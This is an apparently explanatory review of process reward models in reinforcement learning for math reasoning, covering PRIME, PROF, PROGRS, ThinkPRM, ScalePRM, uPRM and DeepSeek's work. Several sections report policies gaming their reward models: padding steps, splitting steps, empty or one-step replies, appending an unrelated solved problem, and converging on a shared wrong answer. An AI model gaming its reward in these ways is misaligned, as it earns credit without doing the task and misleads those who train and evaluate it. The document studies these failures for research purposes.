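The implicit PRM beat Yuan and colleagues' own version of Math-Shepherd in best-of-64 tests on MATH. They calculate that collecting Math-Shepherd's step labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Training the implicit PRM further on those labels brought no improvement. But the Qwen study showed that best-of-N is a poor test of whether a scorer can locate errors.

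### One round of PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned this scorer into a training method. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. The reward model and the reference model agree at first, so every token initially scores zero. Each round then goes as follows:

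1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks them. A mathematics answer earns 1 or 0, and code earns the share of tests it passes.
3. A filter removes problems on which the policy's success rate is too high or too low.
4. The reward model scores every token of the remaining solutions, then trains on the same solutions with the check's results as labels.
5. The policy update uses an advantage that combines both rewards.

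PRIME calculates the outcome part of the advantage with RLOO, the group comparison that PURE also used. If one of four solutions is right, it gets +1 and each of the others gets −0.33. For the process part, PRIME subtracts the other solutions' average token reward from each token's reward, then adds up the results from the current token to the end of the solution.

Summing step scores led to padding in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where every step earned a positive reward. PRIME's token rewards can be negative. Before the subtraction, the rewards from any point onwards add up to r(y) − q, where r(y) is the final score and q is the value already reached, so filler that leaves the value unchanged earns nothing.

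PRIME's step rewards can change which policy is best, although Cui and colleagues describe them as potential-based reward shaping and say that the best policy stays the same. The rewards add up to the reward model's own score instead of the true outcome, and that score can differ between two solutions with the same answer. A policy can therefore gain by writing whatever the reward model overrates.

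### Why PRIME keeps updating the reward model

With a fixed PRM, a policy can exploit an overrated phrase indefinitely. In PRIME, solutions containing the phrase go through the outcome check. Those with wrong answers become training examples for the PRM with a label of 0, so the phrase stops earning extra reward in later rounds. Training already needs these checks, so the labels require no extra work, unlike new step labels for an ordinary PRM.

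This protection covers only exploits that lead to wrong answers. A solution that is padded or contains a false step still gets a label of 1 if its answer is right, and the reward model may learn to favor such solutions.

To test the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on 500,000 extra solutions from other models, then froze it in one run and updated it in another. The frozen model was good at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones at first, but got steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated model improved, and its policy got better results than the one in the frozen run. A reward model that started as a copy of the initial policy, without the extra training, worked better than either. The researchers suspect that it suits the policy's text because it has learned only from that text.

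Accuracy in this test means scoring a correct solution above an incorrect one. The result is good evidence that updating preserves the model's ability to rank whole solutions, but not that the model correctly identifies which step is wrong.

### What PRIME added to the outcome check

The next table compares PRIME with the same training algorithm, RLOO, using the outcome check alone. Both runs had 240 training steps.

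| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome check | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9 for training with the outcome check alone, which would put PRIME 4.1 points ahead. But the seven scores listed beside that figure average 38.1, so either the reported average or one of the scores is wrong. If the scores are right, PRIME leads by 2.9 points, and the outcome check alone accounts for 9.3 of the 12.2 points PRIME gained by step 240. The paper's headline gain of 15.1 points compares a longer PRIME run with the model before reinforcement learning.

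Adding PRIME also raised the average with three other algorithms, by 1.7 points for GRPO, 1.8 for REINFORCE (a simpler algorithm) and 3.6 for PPO. The tables give one result per setting, but it would be surprising if all four gains were due to luck.

PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, about 28% longer (the paper's text gives 24%), so PRIME was still about twice as fast overall. It was also much faster than VinePPO, which estimates step values during training by sampling completions of partial solutions. With a small model, VinePPO took 13.9 hours for 96 steps, while PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached about the same accuracy (18.8% against VinePPO's 18.4%).

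It is less clear that the gains come from better credit for individual steps. Cui and colleagues also tried using q only as a baseline, so that a token's advantage was o − q. If we leave out the averages over other solutions, PRIME's advantage is o + r(y) − q. The only difference is r(y), the reward model's score for the whole solution, which is the same for every token. With REINFORCE, the average was 36.0 for the outcome check alone, 36.6 with q as a baseline and 37.8 with PRIME's full reward. So two-thirds of the gain came with adding r(y), which doesn't distinguish between steps. It may help by giving different scores to wrong answers, which the outcome check scores the same. Gaps of about a point are too small to support a firm conclusion.

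When PRIME training skipped the initial fine-tuning, the base model improved very quickly but leveled off after about 50 steps, possibly because its solutions had become less varied.

### Choosing which solutions to learn from

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROF, a method that uses the PRM's scores only to filter solutions. The policy generates more solutions than it needs for training, PROF discards some of them based on their step scores, and the policy trains on the rest with the outcome reward alone.

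Their main concern is right answers with bad reasoning. They asked Claude to judge 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.28% of those with right answers. In one example, the task is to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution starts by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. This reveals nothing, because the sides would be unequal anyway, but the solution still gives the right answer, two weighings.

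The filter ranks right and wrong solutions separately by their average step score, with a penalty for solutions that have a single step or too many. It then keeps the two groups as equal in size as possible. If 11 of 16 solutions are right and the filter keeps eight, it keeps four from each group:

- Of the right solutions, it keeps the four with the highest step scores, which should remove lucky guesses.
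- Of the wrong solutions, a version called PROF-BOTH keeps the four with the lowest step scores, so training is less likely to punish sound steps that came before a late slip. PROF-POS picks four at random.

The formula printed for PROF-BOTH would keep the incorrect solutions with the highest scores, but the paper's abstract and introduction describe the rule given here.

Under this rule, a high step score can't make up for a wrong answer, and padding can't increase a solution's reward. The policy may still drift towards a style that the PRM overrates, because it learns from the correct solutions that the PRM scores highly, but that style can only help a solution that is correct.

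Ye and colleagues compared PROF with GRPO using only the outcome reward, and with a method they call Blend, which adds the average step score to the outcome reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

| Policy | Outcome check | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
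| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Blend did worse than the outcome check every time. Its solutions became long and repetitive, and the policy's word choice lost nearly all its variety. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) reports a similar risk for agents. Training remained stable when the step rewards were normalized against the outcome, but other ways of combining the two could make it collapse.

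PROF-POS beat the outcome check for all three policies, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. PROF-BOTH did better on the 7-billion-parameter model but fell below the outcome check on LLaMA. Ye and colleagues suggest using PROF-POS when the PRM is less reliable, because it never uses step scores to judge wrong answers.

PROF also worked well with a weaker PRM. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which the Berkeley policy had thoroughly exploited, the two versions still averaged 51.0 and 50.5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Sampling and scoring extra solutions takes more compute per update, but the researchers report a gain of almost two points over GRPO when both use the same amount of compute.

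### Did selection improve the reasoning?

Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of the correct answers from the model trained with PROF, a small improvement on the 8% for ordinary GRPO. The figure before reinforcement learning was 26%, so training on outcomes alone seems to have removed most of the flawed reasoning, although the samples may not have covered the same problems.

The researchers also took solutions that both policies had got right and ran eight continuations from each step. The success rate was higher for PROF on every benchmark, by 9% to 37%. This rate measures how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

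The effect was modest because the filter removed only somewhat more flawed solutions than random selection would have. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% if half had been dropped at random. This reduced the share of flawed solutions among those with right answers from 26% to only about 18%.

### Comparing wrong answers with each other

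A model trained with PROF learns nothing from a problem if all the solutions PROF keeps are wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) introduces PROGRS, a method meant to let the model learn from these problems too. PROGRS puts the step scores back into the training signal but makes them relative when the answer is wrong.

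PROGRS combines a solution's step scores into one number, S. S is an average over blocks of three steps, reduced where scores within a block vary a lot. A right solution gets S as its bonus, and a wrong solution gets S minus the average S of the wrong solutions in its group. PROGRS multiplies the bonus by a weight and adds it to GRPO's usual advantage.

In one example, the task was to maximize (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The policy assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, although the maximum is about 0.81. The solution was orderly, and its S was 0.736. The wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643, so the bonus was only the difference, 0.093.

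The numbers below are invented and use a weight of 1. The last column shows what would happen if wrong solutions kept their full S.

| Solution | S | Bonus | GRPO advantage | Total | Total with full S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.9 | +0.9 | +1.73 | +2.63 | +2.63 |
| wrong, one late slip | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.58 | −0.38 | +0.12 |
| wrong, several errors | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.58 | −0.48 | +0.02 |
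| wrong, confused | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.58 | −0.88 | −0.38 |

Training with full scores would make two of the three wrong solutions more likely, whereas training with relative scores makes all three less likely and lowers the best one the least.

Subtracting the average only from wrong solutions widens the gap between right and wrong ones, by 0.5 in this example, so it also works like a larger outcome reward. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction doesn't change the expected update and only makes it less noisy, which would be true if they subtracted the average from every solution. Their tests are consistent with the wider gap helping. When they subtracted a single average from all solutions, with four solutions per problem, accuracy on MATH500 was 63.8% instead of 74.1%.

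The table compares PROGRS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used only the outcome check. Both methods were used to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems. The number after each name is the number of solutions per problem, and the averages cover the six rows above them.

| Benchmark | DAPO-8 | DAPO-16 | PROGRS-8 | PROGRS-8 with full S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
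| AIME 2025 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| AMC23 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
| MATH500 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 74.9 | 67.8 |
| Minerva Math | 14.6 | 18.8 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| Average | 30.7 | 31.5 | 35.6 | 32.2 |

PROGRS beat DAPO-16 on all six benchmarks with half as many solutions per problem, though DAPO-8 did best on AIME 2025. Most of the lead disappeared when wrong solutions kept their full scores. The results are averages over ten runs, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers repeated the training or only the evaluation.

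With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the advantage held on only some benchmarks. PROGRS led the better outcome-only model on MATH500 (81.5 against 77.3), Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. It trailed on both AIME sets and on AMC23, where the gap was nine points, so the two averaged about the same. The PRM had 7 billion parameters in both experiments, so the smaller policy may have benefited from a scorer that was better at mathematics than it was. The efficiency comparison also leaves out the compute used to run the PRM.

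PROGRS is most vulnerable to PRM errors when every solution in a group is wrong, because the policy then learns only from the PRM's ranking. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report stable training, but they used a version of Qwen's PRM, which had given a perfect score to an empty opening sentence in the Berkeley study. In a group of failed attempts, such a sentence would get the largest bonus.

*HaPRL* (2026), which trains a visual search agent, avoids this risk by multiplying the process score by the outcome, so a wrong answer scores zero however good its steps look. The agent learns nothing from a group of failures, but unlike an agent trained on the outcome check alone, it can learn from a group of successes by comparing how well each one gathered its evidence.

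*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the weight of the step reward in a reward that also depended on the outcome. With no step reward, training made the model worse than the pretrained model at abductive tasks, which ask for the explanation behind a set of observations. A step-reward weight of 0.2 was enough to recover the lost performance.

### Steps checked against a reference solution

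Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared process and outcome rewards directly, without a learned PRM. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K using GRPO with five solutions per problem. For the process reward, a program compared the calculations in each solution with those in the dataset's reference solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions over 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward came from an ordinary outcome check.

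They kept the other training settings the same and changed only the weights of the two rewards.

| Process weight | Outcome weight | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The model trained with only the process reward scored almost ten points higher than the one trained with only the outcome reward. The untrained model scored 33.13%, but it had to answer without writing out any steps, so the gains over it come partly from reasoning step by step.

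Each result comes from a single training run with no confidence interval, and Palandye and colleagues call the gap indicative rather than statistically confirmed. With 1,319 test questions, the choice of questions alone is unlikely to produce a ten-point gap, but a different random seed in training might change the gap. The researchers interpret the dip at a process weight of 0.1 as a conflict between the two rewards, but the dip is small enough that it may not be a real effect.

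The process reward also contained much more information, because it drew on a complete worked solution for every problem. The last calculation in a worked solution usually produces the final answer, so matching the steps largely includes matching the outcome. The result is closer to DeepMind's finding that worked solutions help than to evidence for a learned PRM. The program may also reject a valid solution that uses different steps from the reference.

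The effect on the reasoning is harder to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, the process reward produced more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference length. The paper's own measurements on 45 questions show the opposite:

| Training | Valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length | Matched steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56% | 3.00 | 79% |
| process only | 22% | 6.49 | 64% |
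| outcome only | 40% | 3.64 | 77% |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 60% | 3.49 | 84% |

The model trained only to match reference steps had the lowest share of matching steps. This unexpected result suggests a problem with the measurement or the small sample. The model's solutions were often too long and self-contradictory. Adding a 10% weight on the final answer lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but coincided with an increase in solutions with valid reasoning, from 10 to about 27 of the 45.

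## Verifiers that reason before scoring, and verifiers trained without labels

Most of the PRMs described so far immediately output a number for each step, and were trained using human labels or known answers. More recent generative verifiers write out a check of each step before giving a verdict, and two recent methods train verifiers without step labels or known answers. Policies trained with these verifiers have matched or beaten policies trained on known answers, but they have also exploited the verifiers.

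### Writing a check before the verdict

A PRM that outputs a number does a fixed amount of computation on each solution, no matter how subtle the solution's reasoning is. A generative verifier can write more about a difficult step, for example by redoing a calculation or trying another approach. Users can also improve accuracy with more computation, either by averaging several checks of the same solution or by prompting the verifier to check its work again.

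Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *Process Reward Models That Think* that prompting a reasoning model to check solutions works poorly. Changing a few words of the instructions changed the F1 score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors, by up to 3–4 points. The models sometimes solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

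The researchers fixed most of this with a small amount of training. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K, and kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which covered about 8,000 steps, and fine-tuned several models on them to produce ThinkPRM.

The researchers also trained an ordinary PRM for comparison, using the same base model and all 712,000 step labels in their copy of PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. In best-of-N tests outside mathematics, ThinkPRM led by 8% on 86 physics questions (about seven questions) and by 4.5% on 200 coding problems (about nine problems). Its advantage in mathematics came mainly from harder problems, where a written check should help most.

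The researchers describe this as using 1% of the labels, but that counts only the labels on the checks they kept. They also needed labels to reject the others. Much of ThinkPRM's ability came from the reasoning models it started from, but step labels still mattered. When the researchers filtered checks only by whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, they got twice as many checks but a clearly worse verifier.

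ThinkPRM's main drawback is the extra computation it needs. For each solution, it generates a check that is typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, with a limit of 8,192, while an ordinary PRM only has to process the solution. Gadetsky and colleagues' rerun of PURE generated 512 solutions per update, so checking them with ThinkPRM would mean generating roughly 0.5 to 2.6 million more tokens per update.

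Khalifa and colleagues also found that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, and that the verifier becomes more likely to reject later steps after rejecting one. They did not use ThinkPRM to train a policy.

### How ScalePRM replaces labels with votes

The method in *ScalePRM*, by researchers at UCLA, Amazon and New York University, removes the human labels as well. It has five stages:

1. A 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems.
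2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks each solution 16 times without seeing the known answer.
3. A majority vote decides whether each step is correct. The method then picks one written check at random from those that agree with the vote on every step.
4. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct learns to reproduce these checks, about 63,000 in total.
5. The trained verifier supplies the reward for a policy.

The researchers trained one version that writes an explanation before each verdict and another that gives only the verdicts. They also tried other ways of creating the labels. The table shows average F1 scores on ProcessBench.

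| Source of the labels | Verdicts only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| one check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| one check, then criticized and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| checks that used the known answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step gave the best results, slightly better than showing the checker the known answer. The researchers think the answer biases the checker, which then passes flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in those that don't. But showing the answer still raised the score to 66.4, from 63.9 for a single check without it. The paper mentions 16 checks only for the voting methods, so the labels based on known answers probably came from single checks. A vote among 16 checks that used the answer might have done better still.

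Some of the improvement remains without a larger checker. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did the checking itself, voting raised the trained verifier's score from 61.8 to 65.1. The same model scored 52.2 when only prompted to find errors.

### Training a policy on the verifier's verdict

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if the verifier's final verdict on the solution was "yes" and 0 otherwise. The step verdicts therefore affected the reward only by influencing the final verdict.

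| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before reinforcement learning) | 79.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 52.5 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| known answers | 83.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 59.1 | 40.0 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| verifier, verdicts only | 82.8 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 62.5 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 44.1 |
| verifier with explanations | 85.4 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 66.3 | 42.7 | 40.1 | 47.4 |

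Using the verifier with explanations as the reward gave better results than using known answers on all six benchmarks, though by only one problem on each AIME set. Averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, the scores were 45.2 with the verifier and 41.4 with known answers, so luck in sampling doesn't fully explain the gap. Differences between training runs could still explain part of it, since the paper gives only one result per reward.

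The researchers attribute the gain to the richer feedback in the explanations. But the policy receives only a yes or no, so the explanations can help only by changing that verdict. For example, the verifier may have rejected correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The verifier was also twice the size of the policy and had been trained using a still larger model, so some of the gain may come from those models' existing knowledge of mathematics.

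The verifier that trained the better policy scored lower on ProcessBench, 65.7 against 67.5. This is further evidence that finding errors in a fixed set of solutions is a different task from supplying a good reward.

A method called Selective Advantage improved results further by using the step verdicts directly. A step keeps its advantage only if its verdict agrees with the direction of the update, so training no longer discourages, for example, a sound step in a failed solution. The method averaged 44.0 on MATH500 and the two AIME sets, compared with 41.1 using the final verdict alone and 38 using known answers.

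### Exploits and rules

The results above depend on rules that the researchers added after policies exploited the verifier. In early runs, a policy would attempt the problem, then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. One problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The policy answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The verifier gave the whole text a reward of 1.

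With both step verifiers, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. An outcome-only version lasted about 400 steps before collapsing. Writing explanations evidently didn't help the verifier detect that it was judging the wrong problem. The researchers stopped this exploit by rewarding only solutions with exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, and nothing after the answer.

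Step verdicts gave the policy another way to exploit the reward. One reward gave 60% of its weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of steps marked correct. If a failed solution has one bad step among five, the second part is worth 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. Splitting the correct steps until the solution has 39 steps in total raises this to 0.39. The policy did learn to split its steps. Between training steps 80 and 270, its solution to the same problem grew from 19 steps to 39.

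Selective Advantage also led to solutions being split into more steps, but for a different reason. The verifier missed more errors as solutions grew longer, so fewer steps lost their advantage. The researchers added step penalties to control both this splitting and the single-step solutions that another of their rewards had encouraged.

### A PRM trained on a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues also train a PRM without labels or known answers. Their method, uPRM, uses the probabilities that a general language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step, rather than asking a model to write checks.

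To score the claim that the first error is at step j, the method marks every earlier step with a plus and step j with a minus. It then adds up the logarithms of the model's probabilities for these marks:

S(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to a plus after each of three steps. The table shows the product of the probabilities for each possible claim, and the score S is the logarithm of that product.

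| First error | Product |
|---|---|
| step 1 | 0.1 |
| step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 |
| none | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 |

The most plausible claim is an error at step 3. To get better judgments, the researchers place about 13 marked solutions in sequence in the same text, so the model judges each one with the earlier solutions and their marks as examples. They then use reinforcement learning to train the PRM to propose error positions that give a high joint score. The finished PRM outputs numbers directly and takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

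The joint score could be very high when every solution had the same label, such as "no error" or "error at step 1", because the language model continued the pattern. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of the labels fall at these two extremes.

Training raised the average ProcessBench score to about 48, from about 37 for the same language model marking each solution separately. But that language model scores higher, at 52.2, when prompted as a critic in *ScalePRM*'s comparison. In best-of-8 tests, uPRM scored 60.1, within a point of all nine supervised PRMs in the comparison, but such tests had already proved poor at separating good PRMs from bad ones.

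### Reinforcement learning with and without labels

The training comparison is more informative. Gadetsky and colleagues ran PURE with uPRM and with the supervised PRM described earlier. The supervised PRM has the same base model and learned from the same PRM800K solutions, but with human labels. The table averages scores on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench over up to three training runs. An asterisk marks results from the last checkpoint before the policy exploited the PRM, and a dash means the policy collapsed too soon to test.

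| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| known answers | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| supervised PRM | – | – | 45.8* |
| supervised PRM, 10% known answers | 47.2* | – | 46.5* |
| uPRM | 48.6* | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| uPRM, 10% known answers | 48.2* | 54.1 | 47.2 |

uPRM did better than known answers with all three policies, most clearly with the smallest. The 14-billion-parameter PRM is much larger than that policy, so as with ScalePRM, some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge.

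The bigger difference was in how long each PRM could be used before a policy exploited it. All three policies exploited the supervised PRM, but with uPRM the two mathematics models completed all 532 updates without any sign of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B did exploit uPRM, but after about 100 updates, compared with about 30 for the supervised PRM. It also drifted less from the starting model with uPRM, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text.

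The policy trained with uPRM also exploited its reward differently. It wrote one correct step and stopped, whereas the supervised PRM had rewarded empty replies. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that there are two cases, wrote them down and stopped. uPRM gave this correct but incomplete reply a reward of 0.99.

### The follow-up run

uPRM and the supervised PRM differed in two ways, their labels and their training method. To separate these, the researchers trained another PRM with ordinary supervised learning, but on labels that uPRM had produced. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B.

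The policy no longer gave empty replies, but it still exploited the PRM by putting its whole solution into one long step, as PURE's researchers had also seen. When asked for the largest whole number n for which 1/3 + n/7 < 1, it solved the inequality, tested 4 and 5, and correctly answered 4, all without a step break.

The researchers conclude that the labels mainly determine which exploits a PRM allows. Changing only the labels made the empty replies disappear, which supports this conclusion. But the policy trained with uPRM itself stopped after one step instead of merging all its steps, so the training method may matter too. The run also used only one base model, and the researchers say they don't yet know why uPRM's labels make a PRM harder to exploit.

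### What agreement can show

Both methods treat a model's consistent judgments as if they were correct. This works when the model's errors are random. If a single check catches a certain false step 70% of the time, a majority of 16 independent checks (at least nine) will catch it about 93% of the time. But if a single check catches it only 30% of the time, a majority will catch it less than 3% of the time. Voting more reliably identifies the model's most common judgment, whether or not that judgment is correct.

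The same kind of step tends to mislead the model each time, so errors are correlated across checks. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of such votes, which implies that N votes carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, 16 votes would be worth 3.9, and no number of votes would be worth more than 4.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even stronger effect, and its best single judge beat the whole panel.

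Those panels combined different models. ScalePRM's 16 votes all come from one model, so their errors may be more strongly correlated. The policy and the models that wrote and checked the solutions also all belong to the Qwen family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate, so using a stronger checker doesn't necessarily make its errors independent.

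Agreement among critiques is still useful evidence that a verdict is right. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) sampled ten critiques of each of 1,152 steps from one model and used disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty to predict the model's mistakes. A randomly chosen wrong verdict had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the critiques also agreed confidently on many wrong verdicts.

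*ScalePRM* tested its labels more directly, against 75 solutions that its researchers annotated themselves. Labels from the step vote agreed with these annotations on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check, so a good deal of the single check's error must have been random. The 89% is harder to interpret by itself, because the paper doesn't report what share of the steps in its sample were wrong. In the sample that Ye and colleagues used, only 11% of steps were wrong, so a labeler who passed every step would also have been right 89% of the time.

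Shared errors matter more once a policy trains on the verdicts, because the policy can learn to produce text that the verifier consistently misjudges. ScalePRM reports an extreme case, in which a policy was rewarded for matching the most common answer among its own 16 solutions. The policy at first kept pace with training on known answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The uniform labels that raised uPRM's joint score are a similar failure, since in both cases the easiest way to be consistent was to ignore the problem.

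More votes can't reveal this kind of failure, so detecting it requires information from outside the model. The researchers noticed the collapse in accuracy by checking against known answers, and they wrote the format rules using their own knowledge of what a valid solution looks like. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. In reinforcement learning, that set would need fresh solutions from the current policy, because examples collected before training can't contain exploits the policy learns later.

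## DeepSeek's changing use of process rewards, 2024 to 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, changed its approach to process rewards twice in less than two years. In *DeepSeekMath*, from February 2024, Shao and colleagues reported that step rewards trained a better policy than outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1*, first released in January 2025, listed PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts, and the company instead rewarded reasoning by checking its outcome. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a policy with a verifier that reads the reasoning but gives one score to a whole proof rather than rewarding each step. Zhihong Shao worked on all three papers, and on Math-Shepherd before them.

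### Step rewards in DeepSeekMath

The step version of GRPO starts from R, the set of all step scores in a group of solutions to one problem, and normalizes each score r:

r̃ = (r − mean(R)) / std(R)

The advantage of token t in solution i is then

Âᵢ,ₜ = the sum of r̃ over all steps of solution i that end at or after t

Suppose the policy writes two solutions, A with three steps and B with two. The scores are invented.

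| Step | PRM score | Normalized score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | +0.60 | −1.20 |
| A2 | 0.8 | +0.17 | −1.80 |
| A3 | 0.3 | −1.97 | −1.97 |
| B1 | 0.9 | +0.60 | +1.20 |
| B2 | 0.9 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

A1 and B1 have the same score but opposite advantages, because each step's advantage includes the scores of the steps after it. Padding can also increase this sum. If B adds a third step scored 0.9, the advantage of B1 rises from 1.20 to 1.60. Gao and colleagues later found that normalizing scores this way only delayed their policy's collapse.

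Shao and colleagues compared the two versions of GRPO on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The version that scores each step did better on two benchmarks, but the paper shows the gap only in learning curves, without numbers, so it is hard to judge whether the difference is larger than the noise. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), a more recent comparison of outcome and process supervision, averages its scores over four runs because the outputs of reasoning models vary so much.

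Both versions used learned reward models, so the experiment compared a PRM with an ORM and not with an outcome check. The closest substitute for an outcome check was a method that fine-tunes the policy on its own solutions that reached the right answer. GRPO beat this method, but GRPO also penalizes bad solutions, which the other method ignores. Math-Shepherd's reinforcement learning experiment also didn't compare a PRM with an outcome check.

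The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling 64 solutions per question. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. They built the reward model's training data with Math-Shepherd's method, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this run rewarded each step or only the whole solution. Training made the model's most common answer right more often but didn't raise the chance that at least one of many samples was right. Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards did raise that chance.

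In a further experiment, DeepSeek retrained the reward model on new solutions from the policy, mixed with 10% of the older data, and then continued training the policy. Accuracy improved significantly, especially after the first round. DeepSeek presented retraining as a way to get better results in 2024, but a year later cited it as a reason to avoid learned reward models.

### The rule-based reward in DeepSeek-R1

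For *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. They suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part checked the outcome, and the format part rewarded the policy for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Neither part depended on whether the reasoning was correct.

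R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for any of this.

The researchers then built R1 itself, adding fine-tuning on worked examples and further reinforcement learning. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base.

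| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 90.2 | 36.2 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 50.0 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2 on AIME 2024. These results show that a large model can learn to reason well without step rewards. The paper reports no matching run with a PRM, so we can't tell whether step rewards would have made the model worse.

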